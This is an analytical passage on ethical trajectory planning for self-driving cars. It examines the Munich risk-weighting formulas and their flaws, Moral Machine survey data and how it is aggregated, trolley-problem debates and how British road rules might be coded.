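The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to police-reported crashes in a US government database, with separate curves for people protected by a vehicle and people who are not. At the same change in speed, the model assigns more harm to an unprotected person. It leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age or sex, as ethics committees had asked.

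H estimates the chance that the person's worst injury will be at least serious on a standard medical scale. Multiplying H by the collision probability gives roughly the chance that the trajectory will seriously injure that person. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But using H still involves a judgement, because it counts a fatal injury the same as a serious one that heals.

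For each trajectory, the planner reduces each road user's risk to a single number, the highest value over the two seconds. It can't add the values because the chance of hitting a cyclist at one moment is closely related to the chance a tenth of a second later. The drawback is that driving close beside a cyclist for the whole two seconds counts no more than coming equally close for an instant.

### The maximum acceptable risk

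Before it compares costs, the planner sorts the candidate trajectories into four validity levels. From best to worst, the levels contain valid trajectories, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, those on a predicted collision course, and those the car physically can't drive. The planner always chooses from the best level that contains any candidates, using a weighted sum of costs to compare the trajectories within that level.

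If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the risk limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however long that takes. When no trajectory is valid, the planner drops comfort and progress from the cost function and minimises risk alone. Among valid trajectories, a large enough time saving can still justify extra risk.

The planner combines the risks that all other road users pose to the passengers, then compares the result with the limit. If the risks R₁ to Rₙ are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − R₁)·…·(1 − Rₙ), so three risks of 0.01 give a combined risk of about 0.03. The planner does this only for passengers, because the car has too little information about the risks other people pose to each other.

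Geisslinger and colleagues leave the risk limit open. They argue that society already accepts some danger in exchange for mobility when it sets speed limits, and that an explicit number would let people debate that trade-off. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* describes a first attempt to derive a number by comparing automated cars with other kinds of transport. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower risk limits could reduce risk.

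That comparison requires care, because the limit applies to each trajectory, and one that sounds strict for a single trajectory may allow a high risk over a whole journey. If every two-second stretch of driving carried a risk of one in a million, the 1,800 stretches in an hour would carry a combined risk of about 1 in 550, far more than most people would accept from a taxi ride.

### Four principles in one sum

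For valid trajectories, the total cost is the sum of costs for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost is itself a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

One version of the preprint repeats J_B in place of J_R at the end of the formula. Read literally, the formula would then cancel out total risk. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has J_R there, which matches their explanation of the formula, so the repetition is almost certainly a misprint.

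With n road users, the terms are:

- Bayes, or total risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n.
- Equality: J_E is the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users.
- Maximin, or worst case: J_M = (the largest H)^γ, with γ at least 1.
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r at least 0 and below 1.

The Bayes term is utilitarian and weights a unit of risk the same whoever bears it. On its own, it would let the car put one cyclist in considerable danger to make several other people slightly safer, so Geisslinger and colleagues added the equality term.

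The Munich team traces the maximin term to John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. The term is based on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely that harm is. Because probabilities are usually tiny, harms are much larger numbers than risks, so the exponent γ scales them down.

The exponent γ affects the planner's choice more than its role as a correction suggests. Suppose one trajectory carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a collision with harm 0.6, and another a 1 in 100 chance of a collision with harm 0.5. Each trajectory puts only one of two people at risk. With equal weights and γ = 6, the first trajectory costs about 0.047 and the second 0.023, so the planner picks the second, which is 10,000 times as likely to end in a collision. With γ = 10, the costs are about 0.0060 and 0.0085, and the planner picks the first, which is the sensible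 choice. People could agree on all three weights in a public debate and still overlook the exponent, which decides the choice in this example.

#### Giving less weight to people at fault

The responsibility term reduces the weight given to a person's risk when that person helped create the danger. An r of 0.5 is meant to halve the person's share of the Bayes term, but the equality and maximin terms still include the person's full risk. This approach is milder than nuTonomy's strict ranking by fault.

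Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner works out a reachable set for each road user, which contains every place the person could lawfully and physically reach. If a predicted collision lies outside that set but the person could cause it by breaking a rule, the person bears some responsibility. The second ground is the danger a vehicle brings to the road, so motorised road users always have a small responsibility value r that depends on their mass. The third is room for manoeuvre, which puts a driver who runs into the vehicle in front at fault.

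Geisslinger and colleagues hope that the term will discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars and counting on them to brake. The term also makes a person's protection depend on local law. Crossing between junctions is legal in some countries and illegal in others, so it would lower a pedestrian's weight only where it is illegal. The sensors can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker, an example Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. They leave the size of r for different violations to later research.

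Another problem with the printed formula is that it divides J_B by the number of road users, n, but not J_R, so a responsible person's risk enters the combined terms with the factor 1/n − r. With five road users and an r of 0.5, the factor is −0.3, and these terms reward the planner for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say they chose the shared weight w_B to prevent this. Dividing J_R by n as well would make the factor (1 − r)/n, which is always positive and presumably what they intended.

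### When equality makes everyone worse off

The equality term has a problem that correcting the notation would not fix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people would suffer the same harm if the car hit them, and that neither is responsible. Two trajectories are equally quick and comfortable, so they differ only in their Bayes and equality terms.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
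| Risk to the first person | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Risk to the second person | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Bayes term | 0.0100 | 0.0045 |
| Equality term | 0 | 0.0070 |
| Sum with equal weights of 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0115 |

The planner picks A, which is ten times as risky as B for one person and 25 per cent riskier for the other. It would pick B only if 0.0045·w_B + 0.0070·w_E were less than 0.0100·w_B, which requires the equality weight w_E to be below about 0.79 times the Bayes weight w_B.

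The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, harming the better-off improves the situation in one respect, even when nobody gains. Most people find that hard to believe about income or health, and it seems no more plausible for the risk of being run over.

Raising the safest person's risk lowers the planner's cost whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, however many people are on the road. A small increase x in that person's risk adds w_B·x/n to the cost through the Bayes term. It also narrows the gap in risk between that person and each of the other n − 1 people, which subtracts 2·w_E·x/n through the equality term.

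One reply is to keep the equality weight at or below that half. This gives up less than it might seem to. For two people, setting w_E to exactly half of w_B turns the sum into

(R₁ + R₂)/2 + |R₁ − R₂|/2 = the larger of R₁ and R₂

multiplied by w_B. The planner then minimises the risk of whoever is worse off. It prefers B to A, because 0.008 is less than 0.010. But it would also prefer risks of 0.006 and 0.006 to B, accepting a higher total to avoid loading so much of it onto one person. That is probably what most people want from equality here, and a larger weight adds only a willingness to make the safer person less safe.

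A designer could instead discard any trajectory that is worse for everyone than some other candidate. This removes A from the example but leaves cases that are nearly as bad. If B's risks were 0.001 and 0.0101, B would no longer be better for both people, and the planner with equal weights would choose A again, even though B would cut one person's risk by 90 per cent and raise the other's by 1 per cent.

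The maximum acceptable risk helps only if the limit happens to rule out A but not B. A limit of 0.009 does this, but a limit of 0.005 makes both invalid, and the planner then compares them on risk cost alone and picks A.

It is reasonable to object that unequal risk is unfair, especially when the safer person is a passenger who benefits from the journey and the other is a cyclist who doesn't. But this objection doesn't justify the original term, because putting the passenger in more danger does nothing for the cyclist, whose risk also goes up in the example.

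Geisslinger and colleagues don't report how often their planner made such choices. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised its use of moral theory more broadly. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the critique, the planner uses some of its principles out of context, and they directly conflict in certain scenarios.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

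Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The ethical planner gave all its principles equal weight.

The responsibility principle played no part in the test, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. This also removed the small responsibility assigned to every motor vehicle, which is the only part of the cost function that favours pedestrians and cyclists as a group. Any protection they received came from the harm model and the other three principles.

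Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Accounting for risk in planning lowered these values for every group. The ethical planner exposed its own car to a level of risk similar to the selfish planner's, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in vehicles because a collision would injure them more severely.

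These are the planner's own estimates of risk, which its cost function was built to reduce. The harm from the simulated collisions is a more independent check, and by that measure the ethical planner largely lost its advantage for pedestrians and cyclists, whose total harm was similar under the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the simulated injuries still give little support to the central claim that the planner protects vulnerable people better than a selfish one.

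The original paper presents these results as charts, but a follow-up study, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023), gives some numbers. Wei and Wang added another cost term for total risk and a revised prediction network. They compared the modified planner with an original version, apparently the Munich planner, in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios.

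| | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the automated car | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to all others | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to pedestrians and cyclists | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19 per cent, while harm to pedestrians and cyclists rose by 11 per cent. Wei and Wang suggest that their heavier weight on overall harm may have caused the rise. That would fit the standard objection to minimising total harm. But the new prediction network could also have caused the change, and a difference of 0.34 may come from a single collision. The table also shows that the original planner failed to finish nearly three scenarios in ten.

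Engineers at the Technical University of Munich had validated the planner only in simulation when the university announced plans to test it on the road with a research vehicle named EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

### Other people's view of the car

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the automated car's perspective. A driver who hasn't seen the car in their blind spot, for example, can't predict its movements as well as it can predict theirs. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This second criticism seems too harsh, because the Munich harm model calculates a separate change in speed for each side and treats unprotected people differently.

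Their own planner gives each pair two risks. R(car, o) is the car's risk from a collision with road user o, based on how uncertain the car is about o. R(o, car) is the risk to o, based on how uncertain o probably is about the car. With N other road users, and d(t) as a factor that adjusts the importance of each moment t, the costs are:

- egoistic: J_e = (w/N)·Σₜ Σₒ d(t)·R(car, o);
- altruistic: J_a = (w/N)·Σₜ Σₒ d(t)·R(o, car);
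- collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a)/2.

The planner adds one of these risk costs to its costs for leaving the desired path and speed, crossing lane markings and making abrupt control inputs. The collective cost counts every unit of risk equally, so it works like the Bayes term. Raising anyone's risk always raises this cost, so it can't favor leveling down, but concentrating the same total risk on one person doesn't raise it.

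Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 from recorded traffic on a US motorway. The collective planner reduced the risk cost to others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with the egoistic planner, and increased the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The ranges reflect three assumed levels of uncertainty about the car.

Pure altruism did worst, exposing the car to much more risk without consistently protecting others better than the collective version did. It also slowed the car, which covered an average of 46.4 metres at the T-junctions when other road users were highly uncertain about it, compared with 52.3 for the egoistic car and 52.0 for the collective one.

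In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well. When it assumed they couldn't, it slowed and took a larger gap further back. A considerate human driver does something similar. The Munich planner's principles wouldn't produce this behaviour, because none of them depends on what others expect.

But the car had no way to estimate what other road users expected. Models that do this barely exist, so the researchers set the uncertainty by hand, and the other vehicles didn't react to the car. The researchers also measured the results with the same risk model that the planners minimised, which gives the collective planner an advantage on collective risk. The finding that the car can noticeably reduce others' risk by accepting slightly more itself is still useful, because the formulas didn't guarantee the size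 of either change.

### The same principles as a limit in training

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich formulas to train a driving policy by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They kept the Bayes, equality and maximin terms and left out responsibility. Instead of subtracting this ethical cost from the reward at a fixed rate, they set a limit η on how much of it the policy could accumulate:

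maximise reward(π), subject to cost(π) ≤ η

Here π is the policy. During training, the software raises a multiplier λ on the excess cost while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers λ otherwise. The multiplier works as a weight, but the designer chooses the limit and the training process determines the trade-off rate.

The ordinary reward still contained fixed values. Arriving added 25 points, hitting a vehicle subtracted 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist subtracted 15, the same as driving off the road.

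Li and Okhrin trained the software on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a selfish version, whose limit applied only to the car's own risk, and a standard version with no risk cost. The average risks with the strictest limit, η = 0.6, were:

| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
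| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The ethical version was safer for its own passengers than the selfish version, which was trained only to protect them. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving benefits everyone in traffic, but the cost limit may be a simpler explanation. The ethical cost adds up three terms, including one for the worst possible harm, while the selfish cost has a single term. Unless the weights made up for this, the same limit of 0.6 was stricter for the ethical version and made it drive more carefully overall. With a limit of 1.0, the selfish version had the lower risk to the car, at 0.025 compared with 0.031 for the ethical version.

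The training method mattered at least as much as the ethical formula. When Li and Okhrin put the costs into the reward as an ordinary penalty, the ethical and selfish versions posed almost the same risk to others, 0.158 and 0.164. Dangerous moments were rare in the recordings, so the software also had to replay them more often to learn from them. Without the extra replay, the ethical version with a limit of 0.6 posed slightly more risk to others than the selfish one.

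In one test scene, similar to the Munich group's overtaking example, the car was following a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to squeeze past, as did two ethical versions trained without some of the improvements. The full ethical version stayed behind the cyclist, although its risk cost gave cyclists no special priority.

### Who should choose the weights

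Geisslinger and colleagues describe their equal weights as an example and don't recommend them for use on the road. They want the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to come from a consensus among all road users. They also expect countries, cultures and even individuals to want different values, and they call user choice an important requirement.

These aims conflict when the user is the passenger. In the lane between the lorry and the cyclist, a passenger who raised the weight on their own safety would move the car towards the cyclist, who had not agreed to the extra risk. Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how much cultural variation would be acceptable and don't explain whose weights should apply when road users disagree.

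For his thesis, Geisslinger ran an experiment on people's preferences among the principles and used the answers to set the weights. Participants can say whether they would accept more total risk in exchange for dividing it more fairly. They are much less likely to have an opinion about the exponent γ, though in the example above it determined whether the car took a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a collision.

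## The Moral Machine: can surveys supply the weights?

The best-known survey of what the public wants from automated cars is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill someone and asked them to choose who would die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

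### How the experiment worked

The Moral Machine site opened in June 2016 and later ran in ten languages. In each dilemma, a car's brakes had failed, and the car could stay on course or swerve. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

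A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random. The software drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, with two each about gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. It also randomly varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine attributes, listed here from the strongest average preference to the weakest:

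| Attribute | Respondents tended to spare | Rather than |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans | pets |
| Number | more characters | fewer |
| Age | the young | the elderly |
| Law | people crossing legally | people crossing illegally |
| Social status | higher status | lower status |
| Fitness | fit people | large people |
| Gender | women | men |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians | passengers |
| Intervention | those off the car's course | those in its path if it did nothing |

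Awad and colleagues measured each preference by its average marginal component effect. This is the probability that respondents spared characters with one version of an attribute, minus the probability for the other version, averaged over everything else that varied. For age, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the elderly. When one group is young and the other elderly, exactly one survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and respondents spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time.

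That percentage could mean that three-quarters of people always spare the young and the rest never do, or that everyone spares them three times in four. Awad and colleagues split the 492,921 users who gave details about themselves by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and found that none of these splits reversed a preference. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, but women did so more strongly.

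### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues put the nine effects on a common scale for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence.

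The clusters differed mainly in the strength of their preferences. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. All three clusters mildly preferred pedestrians over passengers and moderately preferred people crossing legally.

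Several social measures went with these differences:

| Where this is higher | Respondents more strongly favoured | Countries compared |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | larger groups, and the young | 87 |
| Rule of law | people crossing legally | 122 |
| Income per head | people crossing legally | 110 |
| Economic inequality | people of higher status | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | women | 104 |

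People in countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to American ones, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The other correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.50, so these measures leave most of the variation between countries unexplained. Still, random clicking wouldn't produce such patterns, and Awad and colleagues reasonably take them as a sign that the answers reflect something real about each country.

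### From answers to weights

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of the site's comparisons to build a system that could choose for the car. They describe each outcome by a list x of 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male athletes would die and whether the victims were crossing legally. Each voter has a matching list of weights β, and the outcome's score is the weighted sum β·x. Allowing for some inconsistency, the probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

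P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ converts the difference in scores into a probability using the bell curve. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 0.66 gives about 74.5 per cent. For each of 1,303,778 voters, the software finds the weights that make that person's answers most probable, much as inverse reinforcement learning does with recorded driving.

The system then averages everyone's weights and picks the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under this averaged model, any voting rule would accept the same winner if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never ranks an option lower for gaining support. The vote therefore reduces to a weighted sum, which a car can compute instantly. They intend the system as a last resort, for when the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

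The averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of two-way choices and 95.1 per cent of ten-way choices. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut, but this agreement doesn't show that the individual models are right. In a test with artificial voters who had ten weights each, 30 comparisons per voter produced the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time. Real visitors made only about 14 comparisons each, and their models had 23 weights, so many different sets of weights will usually fit one person's answers equally well.

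Later work, which Noothigattu and colleagues cite, improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. This fills gaps in one person's answers with other people's views, but it also makes unusual views look more ordinary. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead treats each country's model as a voter, because the models of individuals were too inaccurate, and warns that its results don't justify using such models in real applications.

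Survey percentages measure how reliably people choose one option over another, but a planner needs a trade-off rate. As Noothigattu and colleagues point out, if people prefer saving a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging weights gives a minority less than its share of the decisions, even though it counts everyone equally, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. They imagine a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, and ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

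Each group's weights are an arrow pointing in some direction, and only the direction affects its choices. If the angle between the arrows is θ, and outcomes are equally likely to differ in any direction, the groups disagree on a fraction θ/180° of choices. The average points somewhere between the two arrows, closer to the majority's. The minority wins a share of the disputes equal to the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by θ. For a minority of 30 per cent, this gives:

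| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The minority loses most where its disagreement is greatest, which is also where a fair procedure would matter most to it. Exaggeration makes this worse because, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

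One alternative is to let a randomly chosen person's preferences decide each case. A 30 per cent minority would win 30 per cent of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying about their preferences. But two identical cars could treat the same pedestrian differently by chance, and that would be hard to defend to the pedestrian's family.

### What the answers leave out

The site's visitors were self-selected. Of those who gave details, 27 per cent were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties with a college education. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects held up except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers, which is the most relevant to how the Munich planner divides risk. Reweighting also can't correct for other traits that make people more likely to take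 part.

The dilemmas made every death certain and every character perfectly recognisable. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say it kept the project manageable. The answers therefore don't cover most of a planner's cost function. None of the nine attributes involves delay, comfort or a small probability of harm, so the 40 million answers can't show whether a car should pass the stopped van.

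The forced choice creates another problem. A respondent who thinks a car should ignore social status still has to choose one of the two groups. Indifferent respondents might click at random, and their answers would cancel out on average. But a faint leaning counts as much as a firm conviction, and no respondent can object to the question. In the experiments reported in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025), participants preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers rather than to AI, a view that respondents to the Moral Machine could not express.

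### Keeling's defence of trolley cases

The dilemmas are based on philosophers' trolley problems, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends their use against four objections.

According to the first argument, cars won't face such cases. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face the dilemma, and that a car going fast enough to face it probably lacks the control to choose. Keeling replies that this wouldn't make the cases irrelevant. The ideal gas law helps to explain real gases even though it assumes particles without size, and a simplified case can similarly isolate one morally relevant feature.

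Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. The car can brake and let the motorcyclist kill them, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it must matter too. A planner that counts only its own car's collisions would also brake, but only because its cost function leaves out the pedestrians' deaths.

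The second objection, from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers that a planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, so somebody has to settle the values first, and trolley cases help with that.

This works for finding out which features matter, but a cost function also has to specify how much they matter. Some concerns also arise only under risk. For example, people may mind if one cyclist bears most of a small danger so that several passengers can save time. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include this concern, but a choice between certain deaths can't show how strongly people hold it.

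The third objection is that cars can't reason the way trolley cases suggest, because their software often learns its behaviour instead of following explicit moral rules. Keeling concedes that this rules out using the cases as inputs to a crash algorithm, which would also need knowledge a car won't have. He wants instead to use them to explain what makes an action right, and to apply the results in value sensitive design, the method Thornton's group used at Stanford.

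Himmelreich also argued that a trolley case is about an individual's choice, whereas society needs a compromise between people who disagree. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the result but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority could endorse something immoral. That seems right, but it limits how far his defence of dilemmas supports the Moral Machine. He defends them as a tool for moral argument, where a good counterexample can refute a popular principle. A survey that turns answers into weights leaves out such arguments. Awad and colleagues themselves say that public preferences shouldn't necessarily be the main basis for policy.

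### Asking about ordinary traffic

Newer studies ask about more of what a planner does. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, start one step earlier than the Moral Machine, by asking which attributes belong in the weighted sum at all. They took an initial list from medical ethics and moral psychology, then asked 100 people to rate how relevant each attribute was in a set of traffic scenarios, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Half the scenarios were critical, with a high probability of harm, and half were ordinary driving. Some of the average ratings were:

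| Attribute | Critical | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Pedestrian's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Social status came last in both kinds of scenario, though it was fifth of nine in the Moral Machine. Gros and colleagues suggest that forced choices, cultural differences and the progressive views of students may explain part of the gap. Their participants were recruited on a campus and were all aged 18 to 34. About half thought the original list of attributes was incomplete, and participants' suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. The extended list still omits passengers' comfort, which almost every planner includes.

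A rating of relevance mixes the weight with the size of what is at stake, so the ratings don't support Gros and colleagues' inference that the weights may need to change when a situation becomes critical. Suppose passing the van carried a 1 in 100 chance of a collision instead of 1 in 100,000. The collision cost would rise from 10 to 10,000, and the 40 points for crossing the line would hardly affect the decision. Respondents would call legality less relevant, although its weight hadn't changed. To separate the two, a survey would have to vary the amounts, for instance by asking how long a wait would justify crossing the line.

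Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied judgments of everyday traffic situations with no threat to life. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver followed the rules, and whether a collision resulted. Some participants read a description and others watched a simulation. Character had the strongest and most consistent influence, while the effects of rules and collisions were less robust. Character is hard to represent in a cost function, which scores what a car does and has no obvious term for what sort of driver it is. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that the way a car accelerates, brakes and deals with others may play a similar role to character.

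The format also changed how much each factor counted, so weights taken from a written survey might differ from those taken from a video of the same event. Professional ethicists did tend to agree about these cases even when they held different moral theories, which Cecchini and colleagues take as support for building shared judgments into cars. But their ethicists all came from one bioethics journal's mailing list, and agreement that a manoeuvre was acceptable doesn't provide a trade-off rate.

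### Where the law overrides the survey

In 2017 a German government commission published ethical rules for automated driving. As Awad and colleagues report them, Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, which matches the survey. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more. It also prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which contradicts one of the survey's strongest preferences. Germany's 2021 law on automated driving also prohibits weighing people by personal features.

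Awad and colleagues warn that officials who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills a child in a dilemma. They don't argue that the survey should decide the rules. Lawmakers can sensibly use the data to identify which rules they will need to defend, without treating the results as instructions to change them.

A car can take extra care around children without breaking the ban. Gros and colleagues ask why respondents protect children. People may think that a child is less able to get out of the way, or that a child has had less of a life than an older person. The first reason belongs in the estimate of risk, and only the second requires giving the child a higher weight. For example, a car can slow down near a school because it predicts that children may run into the road, while still giving every life the same weight.

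The ban rules out much of the national variation. The three clusters differed most clearly over age, status, gender, fitness and pets. A country with rules like Germany's can't use the first four in its weights, and Rule 7 already puts people before pets. That leaves two differences between countries, in how strongly people favour saving the larger number and in how much protection they would take away from someone crossing illegally. The second could help set the size of the Munich planner's responsibility term. In countries with weaker institutions, respondents were more forgiving of illegal crossing, perhaps because so many people there do it.

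Even that evidence concerns deaths that are certain to happen, whereas a planner would apply the weight to small risks thousands of times a day. Countries may differ just as much over how long a driver should wait behind a van or how much room to leave a cyclist. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how many seconds they would wait and how many metres they would leave, or watch how they drive.

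## Britain's road rules: what writing them as code leaves out

The Highway Code already gives British drivers official guidance on many such questions. It mixes legal requirements with advice and leaves much to the driver's judgment. In *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) examined the Code's history to work out what rewriting it for automated vehicles would change.

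Their project included more than 50 interviews with people involved in the technology. One computer scientist at a self-driving company wanted to formalise "all the unwritten rules of the road" crisply enough to code them. He was frustrated that people often settle who is liable only after a crash. "Tell me in advance!" he said. He also thought that if his company's rules turned out to be good, the law should change to follow them. A machine-learning researcher complained that California's driver's manual has nothing about people who cross the street on a skateboard.

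In 2019, researchers writing with a self-driving company called for a complete, machine-readable "Digital Highway Code". It would specify when a car may cross the centre line to get around an obstruction, such as a stopped van, mount the pavement, or pass a broken traffic light.

### Law, advice, custom and concrete

Tennant and colleagues sort the rules of the road into four layers. The examples of physics and custom below are simplified.

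| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | what a driver can do | stopping distance on a wet road |
| Law | what a driver must do | pedestrians must keep off motorways |
| Advice | what a driver should do | flash headlights only to show that you are there |
| Custom | what drivers tend to do | flash headlights to let someone go first |

The last two rows contradict each other, and British drivers mostly follow the custom. They also flash at the car in front to make it move aside, so a flash can mean "after you" or "out of my way", and people use the situation to tell which is meant. In an earlier survey by Tennant, 88 per cent of 8,971 respondents in 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules.

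Before 1930, British law prescribed little about behaviour on the road and relied on courtesy. Public anger about road deaths, especially children's, changed that. The first Highway Code appeared in 1931, and in its foreword the transport minister called it "a code of good manners". In the current version, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice, but ignoring the advice can count against a driver in court. Speed bumps, kerbs and lane widths physically enforce some rules. Police enforce others with discretion and tolerate some speeding.

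Tennant and colleagues predict that coding these rules would flatten the layers into one, harden rules that are now soft, and standardise rules that now differ from place to place. The planners already described support some of these predictions more than others, but every planner that uses a weighted sum flattens the layers. Spending a second over a solid line, leaving a cyclist a narrow gap and refusing to let someone merge now lead to different consequences (a fine, possible blame in court and an angry gesture), and a weighted sum converts all three into points on a single scale.

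How rigid a road rule becomes when written as code depends on the planner's design. A hard constraint removes the discretion that police and drivers now use. A weight replaces that discretion with a fixed threshold for breaking the rule, which applies on every street where the planner predicts the same outcomes.

The prediction about standardising is the least certain, because regional rulebooks and weights learned from local drivers are both attempts to avoid standardisation. Tennant and colleagues doubt that such tuning goes far enough. The developers of responsibility-sensitive safety say that it can adapt to local laws and driving practices, but Tennant and colleagues find its parameters too narrow for that.

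### Self-driving cars on video

If unwritten rules matter as much as Tennant and colleagues think, cars programmed without them should run into visible trouble. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has looked for this trouble in traffic videos. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017) used public recordings of Tesla's driver assistance and Google's self-driving car to study how drivers communicate through their cars' movements and interpret those of other cars.

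Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen then analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos for their study "The Halting Problem" (University of Copenhagen, 2023). Enthusiasts had filmed the videos from the back seats of Waymo and Tesla cars, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*. The researchers concentrated on yielding, and found that some cars failed to give way when others expected it, or failed to go after someone had given way to them.

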